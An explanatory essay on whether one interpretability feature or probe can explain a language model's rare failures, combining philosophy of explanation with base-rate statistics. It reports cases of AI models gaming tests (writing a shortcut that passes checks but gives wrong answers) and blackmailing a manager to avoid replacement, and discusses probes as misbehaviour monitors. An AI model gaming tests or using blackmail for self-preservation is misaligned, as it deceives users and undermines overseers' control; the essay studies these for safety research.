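# Can one interpretability feature or probe explain a model's rare failure?

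## What is being claimed when one feature is said to explain a failure?

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic reported that a feature labelled "desperate" was active in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it cheated on a programming task. The task was to sum a list of numbers faster than a legitimate solution could. After several failed attempts, the model wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would give wrong sums for some other lists. The feature's value rose as the attempts failed and dropped once the shortcut had passed.

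Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output, regularly produces findings that link one feature to a failure, such as cheating. Researchers usually describe the link with a causal verb, saying that the feature "drives", "underlies" or "explains" the cheating. Such a verb can mean at least five different claims, and evidence that is good enough for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

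### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, often thousands of them, called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Researchers can measure or change how far an activation extends along a given direction.

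Some properties of text have their own direction in a model's activations, or nearly so. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) find good support for the view that some concepts lie along directions, but also counterexamples in some models to the view that all of them do. Sofroniew and colleagues found the "desperate" direction by comparing activations across emotions, without using any examples of cheating. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about desperate characters, without using the word, and as many for each of 170 other emotions. They then averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

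A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Suppose an activation has only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, and that training has produced the weights 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 and the constant −0.3. The score is then

0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) + (−0.4) × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.5.

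If the probe flags every score above zero as cheating, it flags this token. A token with the entries 0.5, 1 and 1 scores −0.2 and is not flagged. The three weights form a direction, so scoring a token with a linear probe means measuring how far its activation extends along that direction. That is why Sofroniew and colleagues sometimes call their emotion vectors "emotion probes".

### Sparse autoencoders and feature labels

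Researchers must choose a property before they train a probe, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, two-layer network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The sum leaves out some of the information in the activation. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with a 16-million-entry dictionary. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. A failure could therefore depend on a part of the activation that no dictionary entry captures.

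The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, lists single neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits among them. Claims about failures mostly concern SAE dictionary entries (also called latents) and directions found by contrast. Researchers treat either kind as a single quantity with one value at each token.

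An SAE feature comes without a name, so a person or, more often now, a language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a short description of what they have in common, called the feature label. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an SAE feature that became much more active after training on wrong answers in one narrow field had made GPT-4o behave badly in general. The passages that activated it most included quotations from a Nazi airman, a scheming character in a novel and a misogynist, so the researchers called it the "misaligned persona" feature. In the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT, however, the feature is most active on prompts that ask the model to play an abnormal character to get round its rules. Someone who had seen only those prompts might have labelled it "role-play".

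Sharkey and colleagues point out that labels from top-activating texts rest on correlation alone, and that the method yields plausible descriptions even for arbitrary directions. In one experiment they cite, people gave the same direction in the older model BERT very different meanings depending on which collection of texts they saw. "Desperate" is better supported than most labels, because the researchers started from the word and built the direction to fit it. But it is still a label, and it sounds like a motive. If the researchers had called the same direction "repeated failure against a time limit", fewer readers would think its activity explains cheating.

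### Ablation, steering and patching

Probing leaves the model unchanged, while other techniques alter its activations as it runs. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Steering adds or subtracts a direction at a chosen strength to push the behaviour one way. Patching copies an activation, or a single feature's value, from one run into another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher copies activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

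For the three-number activation described earlier, steering by one full copy of the weights raises the probe's score from 0.5 to 1.06, and ablating the direction lowers it to −0.3, the probe's constant term. Both scores can be calculated before the experiment is run. The experiment tests whether the model then cheats more or less.

### Rare failures and base rates

A rare failure is an unwanted behaviour that occurs in a small share of runs, often well under 1%. The base rate is the share of all runs in which it occurs, and it depends on the model, the prompts and what the graders count. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model plays an email assistant who learns that it will be replaced and that the manager in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues report blackmail in 22% of runs. In a few other runs the model told the entire company about the affair, which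 is arguably worse, but the graders did not count this because it was not blackmail. The cheating on the list-summing task had a base rate of 30%. Neither behaviour is rare on these tests, which were designed to provoke it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that the blackmail figure comes from an early version of the model and that the released version rarely blackmails.

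A low base rate can also arise in two quite different ways. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Now suppose that a failure occurs in one run out of 1,000. Perhaps one prompt in 1,000 triggers it every time, and the rest never do. Or perhaps every prompt triggers it, once in 1,000 samples. The failure is rare across prompts in the one situation and rare across samples in the other. (Actual failures will often be a mixture.)

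If the failure is rare across prompts, something in the prompt sets it off, and a feature read before the response begins might identify that prompt. If the failure is rare across samples of the same prompt, such a reading can't distinguish the failing run from the other 999, because the activations on the prompt are the same in all of them. In the blackmail experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues ran each of six versions of the prompt fifty times. For each version, the values of "desperate" they read before the response were the same in all fifty runs, so they could correlate only with how often each version led to blackmail. Distinguishing a failing run from a successful run of the same prompt requires readings from the response itself, after random sampling has made the runs differ. By then, the feature may be reflecting a failure that is already under way.

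### Five things that "explains" can mean

Someone who says that the "desperate" feature explains the cheating may mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it means here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association | On average, the feature is more active in runs with cheating than in runs without | Whether the difference is of any use for finding the cheating runs |
| Prediction | From the feature's value one can pick out cheating among new runs, with few misses and few false alarms | Whether the feature has any influence on cheating |
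| Control | Raising or lowering the feature changes how often the model cheats | Whether the feature takes such values when nobody interferes |
| Sufficiency | Giving the feature the value it had in a cheating run makes an otherwise honest run cheat | Whether most cheating comes about by some other route |
| Use | In the run that failed, with nobody interfering, the model's computation went through the feature on its way to the cheating | Whether other conditions had to be present as well |

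A claim does not necessarily imply the ones above it. A feature can control a behaviour under steering but hardly vary in ordinary runs, so it does not predict when the behaviour occurs. A feature can also predict the behaviour well without influencing it. For example, hard tests might separately increase the feature's activation and the rate of cheating.

Joshi and colleagues classify claims of this kind using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which distinguishes association (what goes together), intervention (what changes when one changes something else), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very instance had something been different). Their example is refusal, when a model declines harmful requests. If a probe can tell refused prompts from answered ones, refusal can be decoded at that layer. This doesn't show that the model computes refusal there, since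 an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In one case they describe, removing the information behind a highly accurate probe for parts of speech barely affected the model's predictions. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can influence refusal under the conditions they tested, but they have not shown that they found *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may also produce refusals.

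Researchers often make stronger claims than this allows, or at least use words that can be read that way. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. That share depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use out of habit. Joshi and colleagues themselves attribute the problem more to an immature vocabulary than to unreliable findings. In a single article, OpenAI writes that the "misaligned persona" feature "controls" and "mediates" the general misbehaviour, and that a change in the feature's activation "can predict" it. Prediction and control are separate claims, and OpenAI has separate experiments for them. "Mediates" suggests that the model uses the feature, which is harder to show than either.

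What a developer should do depends on which claim is true. Anthropic suggests that teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation could make them less likely to cheat. That makes sense if the model uses the feature. If the feature only reflects repeated test failures, the same training might reduce its activation without reducing the cheating. Anthropic also proposes tracking such features as an early warning of misbehaviour. For this purpose, the feature has to predict misbehaviour well, but it doesn't have to cause it. The "desperate" vector also became active in a coding session when the model was running low on tokens, though no cheating was reported, so a monitor might raise an alarm there too. It would also miss any cheating that happened without the feature. The most serious mistake is probably to conclude that the model is safe because the feature is inactive. That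 conclusion is justified only if the failure seldom or never happens without the feature.

### Why this run failed, and why the model fails at this rate

Sharkey and colleagues trace one strand of interpretability to asking why a model made a particular decision, and another to asking how it solves a general class of problems. Failures raise both kinds of question. An engineer with one alarming transcript wants to know why that run failed, while a company about to release the model wants to know why it fails once in 1,000 runs and whether that rate will hold.

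Steering and ablation experiments mostly measure rates, and the same change in a rate can come from different changes in individual runs. Suppose ablating a feature lowers cheating from 30 runs in 100 to 20. The ablation may have stopped 10 of the 30 original failures and changed nothing else, in which case the feature made a difference to a third of them. Or it may have stopped all 30 and caused 20 new ones, perhaps by disturbing the model in some other way, in which case the feature made a difference to every original failure.

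To learn how a feature affected a single run, one has to repeat the run with the feature changed and everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, in part because someone must first specify what "everything else" includes. Some of this is easy with a language model, since the same prompt, weights and random draws should reproduce the run. But once a token comes out differently, the model is continuing a different text, and the same random draws choose among different options.

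When a failure is rare across samples, part of the reason a particular run failed may be random sampling. A feature could explain why a prompt fails once in 1,000 samples instead of once in a million without explaining why this sample failed and the one before it didn't.

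## Must an explanation of a rare event make the event probable?

Suppose a model fails in 1 run in 1,000 when a certain feature is inactive and in 1 run in 50 when it is active. Failures are twenty times as common when the feature is active, but 49 of every 50 such runs still succeed. If a run with the feature active fails, does the feature explain the failure? Philosophers of science have argued about cases like this since the late 1950s, usually using a disease as the example.

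### Hempel's requirement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* traces the recent debate to one model of explanation and credits the philosopher Carl Hempel with its most influential statement. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) treats an explanation as an argument from laws and particular facts to the conclusion that the event occurred. When the laws have no exceptions, the conclusion follows with certainty. Other laws are statistical. For example, nearly all streptococcal infections clear up after large doses of penicillin, so John Jones, who had such an infection and took penicillin, was almost certain to recover.

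Hempel holds that any acceptable answer to why an event X occurred must give information that "shows that X was to be expected". In the statistical case, the argument is that an F is a G with probability *r*, this case is an F, and therefore, with probability *r*, it is a G. Hempel counts this as an explanation only if *r* is fairly close to 1. He names no minimum, because any exact figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. But 1 in 50 is 0.02, which is far from 1, so on his account the feature can't explain any individual failure.

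Hempel's own example of an urn with 999 white balls and one black ball shows how much this rules out. If someone draws a white ball, the contents of the urn explain the result, since its probability was 0.999. If someone draws the black ball, the contents don't explain the result, although the same urn and the same kind of draw produced it. Likewise, conditions under which a model rarely fails would not explain a failure when one occurs.

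Hempel allows statistical laws to explain totals. A fair coin's probability of one half explains why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because that result had a probability above 0.95, but it doesn't explain why a particular toss came up heads. Similarly, 10,000 runs with the feature active have a probability above 0.95 of producing between 170 and 230 failures. So Hempel could accept that the feature helps explain the total but deny that it explains any individual failure.

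### Paresis and the sweepstakes ticket

Untreated syphilis can lead, years later, to a brain disease called paresis. Nothing else causes paresis, but only a small percentage of people with syphilis develop it. In 1959, the philosopher Michael Scriven used this as an objection to Hempel. If all we know about a man is that he has syphilis, we should predict that he will not get paresis. Scriven argued that if the man does get it, his syphilis still explains it.

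Hempel answered that syphilis alone can't adequately explain paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. If it could, then buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes, since only people with tickets can win.

Hempel also suggested what is missing. Some skin cancers follow intense ultraviolet radiation, but most people exposed to it don't get cancer. Suppose some people are sensitive to radiation and always develop cancer after intense exposure. If an exposed person develops cancer, that is evidence that the person was sensitive, and exposure and sensitivity together were reason to expect the cancer. Hempel calls such explanations "self-evidencing", because the event they explain is part of the evidence for them. He doesn't think this makes them circular, and points out that someone might later find an independent test for sensitivity.

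For the feature, this means looking for a second condition that makes failure nearly certain when the feature is active. For example, the model might fail only if it is also running out of tokens. Finding such a condition would be a real discovery, but until someone can check for it without looking at the outcome, calling the failing run "susceptible" adds very little.

With a language model, a complete record of the weights, the prompt and the random draws trivially meets Hempel's requirement, because it makes the failure certain. But the record doesn't identify any feature, and an engineer who had it would still not know what to change. Hempel saw a similar problem with the statement that anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly the same circumstances, decides to invade Russia. He says that this explains nothing, because it only restates that Hitler decided to invade. A complete record of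 a run is a little better, since one can use it to repeat the run, but it is far from what people want when they ask for an explanation.

### Salmon's answer

Salmon (1971) argued in *Statistical Explanation* that an explanation need not make an event highly probable, and that doing so is not enough to explain it. To support the second claim, he gave examples in which the premises make the event certain or nearly certain but are irrelevant to it. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone else. Similarly, no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but neither does any other man.

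What these arguments lack is relevance. Within a reference class A (people with colds, say), Salmon calls a property C statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Unlike vitamin C, syphilis meets this condition. The probability of paresis is very low in the general population and considerably higher, though still low, among people with untreated syphilis. For Salmon, that increase is enough for syphilis to have explanatory value.

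An explanation need not even raise the event's probability. Salmon imagines a game in which each toss uses one of two pennies, chosen at random. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time. Before we know which penny was used, the probability of heads is 0.5. If a toss lands heads and we learn that the penny was the one biased towards tails, the probability drops to 0.1. Salmon was inclined to say that identifying the penny still explains the heads. Improbable events do sometimes happen, and a correct explanation of one gives it a low probability.

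On this view, the feature is a reasonable candidate, because it raises the probability of failure from 0.001 to 0.02. But Salmon also requires the reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that no further property divides it into parts with different probabilities. Suppose that runs with the feature active fail on 1 in 25 long tasks and never on short ones. An explanation would then have to mention task length. Salmon also requires the cases without the feature to be homogeneous. People without syphilis meet this requirement because none of them develops paresis, but 1 in 1,000 runs without the feature still fails, and those failures have other causes that divide the class further.

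The usual objection is that this account gives the same explanation for two men with untreated syphilis when only one develops paresis, so it doesn't tell us why they differed. Salmon concedes that in medicine there is often good reason to look for a further difference between the patients, but he denies that there must always be one. A uranium-238 atom has a small probability of decaying in any given minute, and according to the best physics he knew, nothing distinguishes in advance the atoms that will decay. If one decays, we can say only that it was a uranium-238 atom and that such atoms occasionally decay.

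Hempel considered it a virtue of his account that nobody could ever explain an event equally well whether or not it happened. Salmon gives this up, so on his account the active feature is part of the explanation of the failing run and also of the 49 runs that went well.

If only certain prompts lead to failure, a model's failures are more like paresis, and it would be a mistake to stop at a feature that gives a 1 in 50 chance of failure. If the failures are rare across samples of one prompt, they are more like uranium decay, and Salmon's answer is right, because the activations on the prompt are the same whether or not the model goes on to fail.

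### Why this rather than that

Specifying whom the sick man is being compared with resolves part of the disagreement about paresis. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question has an implicit set of alternatives, which he called its contrast class. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. Syphilis explains why one man has paresis when his healthy neighbours do not, but not why he has it when other people with syphilis do not.

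Peter Lipton, in his essay *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), made the condition causal. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Buying a sweepstakes ticket therefore explains why the winner won and his neighbour, who never bought one, did not. People seldom mention this because they already know it. Hempel's example correctly shows that buying a ticket doesn't explain why this ticket-holder won and the others lost, but Scriven could have accepted that.

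Likewise, if the feature is a cause of failure, it can explain why this run failed and a run with the feature inactive did not, but it can't explain why this run failed while another run with the feature just as active succeeded.

An explanation should also account for the kind of failure that occurred. Hempel discusses a slip of the pen that Sigmund Freud made one September, when he had few patients and was expecting one on 20 October. Freud wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes, and he explained the slip as the expression of a wish that the patient were already there. Hempel objects that the wish would at most lead us to expect some slip that expressed it, not this particular one. He calls this a partial explanation and says that such explanations claim more than they deliver. A feature labelled "desperate" could have the same weakness. It might explain why a model looked for some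 way out of a task it couldn't do, but not why it cheated instead of reporting that the time limit was too strict.

So does it follow that a feature which doesn't predict a failure doesn't explain it? It follows if Hempel is right that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Otherwise it doesn't. A feature can leave the outcome of each single run very uncertain and still explain why runs of one sort fail more often than runs of another. What poor prediction does show is that some contrast is still unexplained, namely the one between failures and successes at the same value of the feature. (How poor the prediction is depends on the base rate as well, which is the subject of the next section.)

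### The barometer and the storm

Conversely, something can make an event more probable without explaining it, as another well-known example from Scriven shows. When a barometer's reading suddenly drops, a storm is much more likely than on an ordinary day, but the drop neither causes nor explains the storm. A fall in atmospheric pressure over a wide area causes both the drop in the reading and the storm.

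Salmon thought that he could deal with this without bringing in causes. On days when the pressure falls over a wide area, the probability of a storm is the same whether or not the barometer drops. The fall in pressure, as he puts it, "screens off" the barometer from the storm. In general, D screens off C from B within a reference class A if

P(B | A, C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C).

The screened-off property then loses whatever explanatory value it seemed to have.

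The feature could predict the failure without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. In a hypothetical case, a model is run 11,000 times on programming tasks, and some of the tasks have tests that no honest solution can pass.

| | Failures with the feature active | Failures with the feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that no honest solution can pass | 20 of 800 (1 in 40) | 10 of 400 (1 in 40) |
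| Ordinary tests | 0 of 200 | 0 of 9,600 |
| All runs | 20 of 1,000 (1 in 50) | 10 of 10,000 (1 in 1,000) |

The bottom row shows the rates already given, 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000. But among runs with impossible tests, the failure rate is 1 in 40 whether or not the feature is active, and with ordinary tests the model never fails. The feature contributes nothing to the failures. Impossible tests make failure more likely and also tend to activate the feature, so someone who looked only at the bottom row would see a twentyfold increase and might well attribute it to the feature.

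Salmon's test gives the right answer here, but it isn't always reliable. The same numbers could come from a different case, in which the table's first row contains the runs where the model wrote, partway through its response, that it would have to get round the tests, and the second contains the runs where it didn't. If the feature makes the model write this sentence, and writing it leads to the failure, then the feature is a cause of the failure. Yet the sentence screens the feature off, just as the impossible tests did. Salmon's measles example is similar. He says that the presence of the virus supersedes exposure to an infected person as an explanation of the disease, but the exposure is how the patient got the virus.

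So the same frequencies can occur whether a feature has no effect on the failure or contributes to it through a later step. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the feature, the later step and the failure depend on one another.

### Woodward and interventions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward defines an explanation as an account of what would have happened if an intervention had changed the supposed cause. The intervention must affect the outcome only through that cause and be independent of everything else that influences the outcome. Setting a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the reading, but it doesn't cause a storm, so the reading doesn't explain storms.

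In the example, an intervention would lower the feature in the 1,000 runs where it was active. If impossible tests caused both the feature's activation and the failures, about 20 runs would still fail. If the feature caused the failures through the sentence, only about 1 would. Unlike sorting the runs into a table, this experiment distinguishes the two cases even if the researcher has never thought of impossible tests. But it requires changing the feature without disturbing anything else in the model, which is hard.

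Woodward doesn't require the outcome to be probable. If lowering the feature takes the failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, then the feature explains why the rate was 1 in 50 and not 1 in 1,000, even though most runs would have gone well either way. He and Salmon would disagree about a feature that is equally active in every run and so can't distinguish failures from successes. Salmon compares such conditions to having been born, which is true of every boy, delinquent or not, and explains nothing about delinquency. But if removing the feature stopped the failures, Woodward would count it as a cause, one that explains why the model fails at its present rate rather than not at all.

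### What an adequate claim has to state

A claim that answers these objections needs more detail than "the feature explains the failure". It might read: "On programming tasks with a time limit, the model fails in 1 in 50 runs when this feature is active and 1 in 1,000 when it is not. Lowering the feature to its usual value removes the difference. Two-thirds of the failures on these tasks occur when the feature is active."

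The claim that a feature raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 compares two rates. It doesn't explain why one particular run failed. Hempel makes a similar point about a copper rod that someone heats and stretches at the same time. Either the heat or the stretching is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but neither alone explains by how much. Similarly, evidence that a feature raises the failure rate doesn't yet explain why the rate is 1 in 50 rather than, say, 1 in 30.

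It also states which intervention was made and what happened as a result. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers specify both the exact quantity they are estimating (the estimand) and the kind of change they make to the model. Lowering the feature where it is active and raising it where it is inactive are different experiments. The first might stop most of the failures and the second might cause none, for instance if the feature has an effect only when the tests are impossible.

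The phrase "on programming tasks with a time limit" gives the range of inputs over which the explanation is meant to hold. Woodward allows an explanation to hold only within limits. Hanging a weight on a spring explains how far the spring stretches, even though the usual law fails if the weight is too heavy. But one has to know roughly where the limits are. Joshi and colleagues mention a case in which removing part of a model suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the finding did not hold on other kinds of input. This problem is especially likely to go unnoticed with a rare failure, because researchers usually study the failure on prompts they chose for producing it often.

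Finally, the two rates alone don't determine what share of the failures occurred with the feature active. In the table, the feature was active in 1,000 of 11,000 runs, and those runs contained 20 of the 30 failures. If it had been active in 1,000 of 100,000 runs, with the same two rates, those runs would have contained only 20 of 119 failures, or 17%. Even if the feature is a cause, and lowering it brings those runs down to the ordinary rate, about 100 of the 119 failures would remain.

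## Why can a highly significant feature predict almost nothing?

Suppose a model fails in 1,000 of one million runs, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. One of its features is active in 20% of the failures and 5% of the successes. For simplicity, we treat the feature as either active or inactive in each run.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
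| Successes | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All runs | 50,150 | 949,850 | 1,000,000 |

The feature is four times as common among failures as among successes, and with this many runs the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a developer who stopped every run in which the feature was active would stop 50,150 runs, only 200 of which would fail, and would miss the other 800 failures.

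### What a p-value measures

Statistical significance concerns only whether luck could have produced the difference. To calculate a p-value, the researcher assumes that the feature is unrelated to failure, so that it is active in about 5% of both failures and successes. Even then, a sample of 1,000 failures would seldom contain exactly 50 with the feature active. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a variable unrelated to the outcome still gives a significant result in 5% of samples. *P values and the search for significance* illustrates this with predictors of blood pressure. Testing thousands of features at once makes such false positives much more likely.

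The size of a p-value depends on how the observed difference compares with the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. Here the standard error is

√(0.05015 × 0.94985 × (1/1,000 + 1/999,000)) ≈ 0.0069,

or about 0.7 percentage points. The observed difference is 15 percentage points, or about 22 standard errors.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs halves it. The table shows the same feature in three experiments of different sizes. Each p-value is the probability of finding at least the observed number of failures with the feature active if the feature were unrelated to failure.

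| Runs | Failures | Failures with the feature active | Expected if unrelated | Standard errors | p-value | Share of active runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | about 0.016 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 6.9 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 21.7 | about 10⁻⁶² | 0.4% |

The feature picks out failures no better in the last row than in the first. The larger experiment only makes the researcher more certain that the difference isn't zero.

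With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose that in the same million runs, a feature was active in 6.5% of failures and 5% of successes. That difference would be about 2.2 standard errors, enough for a p-value below 0.05. Yet runs with the feature active would fail only 1.3 times in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. Most quantities inside a network probably have at least a slight relation to whether a run fails, so most would be significant in a large enough experiment.

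People who use statistics for a living often confuse statistical significance with effect size. The economists Ziliak and McCloskey checked 182 papers in the *American Economic Review* and found that 70% did not distinguish significance from economic importance. About 70% of those papers did not report how large the effects were.

### Measuring the size of the effect

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is, regardless of the number of runs. There are several kinds of effect size, and they can give very different impressions of the same feature when the failure is rare.

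*Relative risk*, the figure most likely to appear in an abstract, is the failure rate with the feature active divided by the failure rate with it inactive. The two rates are 200 in 50,150 (0.40%) and 800 in 949,850 (0.084%), so the relative risk is about 4.7.

*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are failures. If the developer flags every run with the feature active, 200 of the 50,150 flagged runs are failures, so precision is about 0.4%. *Recall* is the share of failures that are flagged, here 20%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successes that are flagged, here 5%.

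*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. In 19% of such pairs (0.20 × 0.95), the feature is active in the failure and inactive in the success. In another 77%, the two tie because the feature is active in both or inactive in both. The AUROC is therefore 0.19 + 0.77/2 = 0.575, while random guessing would give 0.5.

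If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the squared correlation between the feature and the outcome is about 0.00047, so the feature accounts for less than 0.05% of the variance in outcomes. However, this percentage tends to be low for predictors of rare events, even good ones. A much better probe, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, would account for only about 8%.

Accuracy, the share of runs classified correctly, is the least helpful figure. Never predicting a failure would give 99.9% accuracy, while predicting one whenever the feature is active would give only 94.9%.

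Many features take a range of values rather than just two. For these, researchers often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average value in failures and the average in successes, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A *d* of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. If the values follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and a threshold that gives false alarms in 1% of successes catches only about 6% of failures.

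The relative risk of 4.7 is consistent with the precision of 0.4% because 4.7 times a failure rate of 0.084% is only about 0.4%. Relative risk doesn't include the underlying failure rate, which largely determines whether a feature is useful for predicting a rare failure.

### Why a balanced test set is misleading

Researchers who study a rare failure seldom keep a million runs, because it takes less work to collect the failures and add an equal number of successes. With 1,000 of each, the feature is active in 200 failures and 50 successes, so its precision is 200 in 250, or 80%. Leaving out the other 998,000 successes makes the precision 200 times as high but doesn't change the feature's recall, false-alarm rate or AUROC.

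The smaller set also makes the result less significant. The difference is about 10 standard errors instead of 22, because we have far fewer successes to estimate how often the feature is normally active.

The relation between precision and base rate is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of failures divided by the number of successes:

odds of failure among flagged runs = odds of failure among all runs × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate).

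This feature's recall is 4 times its false-alarm rate, so a flag multiplies the odds of failure by 4. On the balanced set, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. In the million runs, they rise from 1:999 to 4:999, a probability of 0.4%.

Medical tests have the same problem. *BIMS-GA*, a paper about a panel of markers for pancreatic cancer, gives a likelihood ratio of 7.7, meaning that a positive result is 7.7 times as likely in people with the cancer as in people without it. In the samples used to develop the panel, which deliberately included many tumours, 90% of positive results were correct. That share would fall to 46% at a prevalence of 10%, and to 29% at a prevalence of 5%. If only 1 person in 1,000 had the disease, it would be less than 1%.

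Even a far better detector than the feature can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. The probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.97 if it gives only a yes or a no, and on a balanced set 99% of its flags are correct. In the million runs, it catches 950 of the 1,000 failures but raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

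Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the developer sends each flagged run to a slower, more careful check, the probe cuts the number of runs to check from a million to about 11,000 and still flags nearly all the failures. If a flag ends the user's session, the probe interrupts more than ten harmless sessions for every failure it stops.

### How strong an association has to be

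Epidemiologists worked out much of this for medical markers. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, asked how strongly a marker has to be associated with a disease before it can tell who has it. They measured the association by the odds ratio, which in terms of recall and false alarms is

odds ratio = [recall ÷ (1 − recall)] × [(1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ false-alarm rate].

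For the example feature, this is 0.25 × 19 = 4.75. When a failure is rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the relative risk.

For example, epidemiologists consider one form of oestrogen replacement therapy a strong risk factor for cancer of the womb lining, with an odds ratio of about 3. A yes-or-no marker with that odds ratio and a 10% false-alarm rate catches only about 25% of cases. A marker with the same odds ratio that caught 80% of cases would also flag almost 60% of the people without the disease.

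Much larger odds ratios don't solve the problem. In *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, a marker that catches 80% of cases wrongly flags 29% of healthy people if its odds ratio is 10, and still flags 7% if its odds ratio is 50. The probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has an odds ratio of 1,881, but most of its flags are wrong at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

For a continuous marker, the odds ratio depends on the unit. Pepe and colleagues used the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles among healthy people as the unit, and concluded that a marker classifies very poorly unless its odds ratio per unit is at least 16. Even at 16, a threshold that flags 10% of healthy people misses over 40% of cases. If a feature did no better than this on a failure that occurs 1 time in 1,000, fewer than 0.6% of its flags would be correct.

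An odds ratio can also hide important differences in false-alarm rates. In another of their examples, a marker has the same odds ratio in men and women and detects nearly all cases in both (97% in men, 94% in women), but it gives false alarms for 6% of healthy men and only 3% of healthy women. For a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000, a positive result would be correct about 1.6% of the time in men and 3% in women. A feature could likewise have the same odds ratio on coding tasks and ordinary conversation but twice the false-alarm rate on one of them.

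A feature may also be significant but add little to what the developer already knows. Pepe and colleagues looked at two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9 and CA-125. After they adjusted for CA-19-9, CA-125 still had an odds ratio of 2.54 (p = 0.002). But at a 5% false-alarm rate, CA-19-9 alone detected 68% of cases, and the two together detected 71%. Similarly, if a monitor already counts how many tests the model has failed, a "desperate" feature could still be significantly associated with cheating after adjusting for that count, yet hardly improve the monitor.

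### Explaining and predicting as separate aims

Experience in genetics suggests that a better search for significant features might not produce good predictors. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a disease. They found many significant variants, but these proved disappointing for predicting who would fall ill. In *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors*, Lo, Chernoff and colleagues (2015) argue that this is a general problem, because significance and predictive power depend on different properties of the data.

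The million-run example illustrates one direction of their argument, that with enough runs, a small difference between two groups can be many standard errors wide even though the groups overlap almost completely. They also show the reverse, that a highly predictive variable need not look highly significant. Suppose that, on a set of difficult prompts, a model fails whenever exactly one of two features is active, and that each feature is active half the time, independently of the other. Half the runs fail whether or not the first feature is active, and the same is true of the second, so neither is significant on its own, but someone who knew the state of both could predict every failure.

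On a much-studied breast-cancer dataset, Lo and colleagues reduced the classification error from 30% to 8% with a method that does not select variables by significance. This is good evidence that selecting by significance can miss useful information. But the same method might not find a good predictor of a rare failure. An 8% error rate would be useless there, because always predicting success is wrong only 0.1% of the time in the example.

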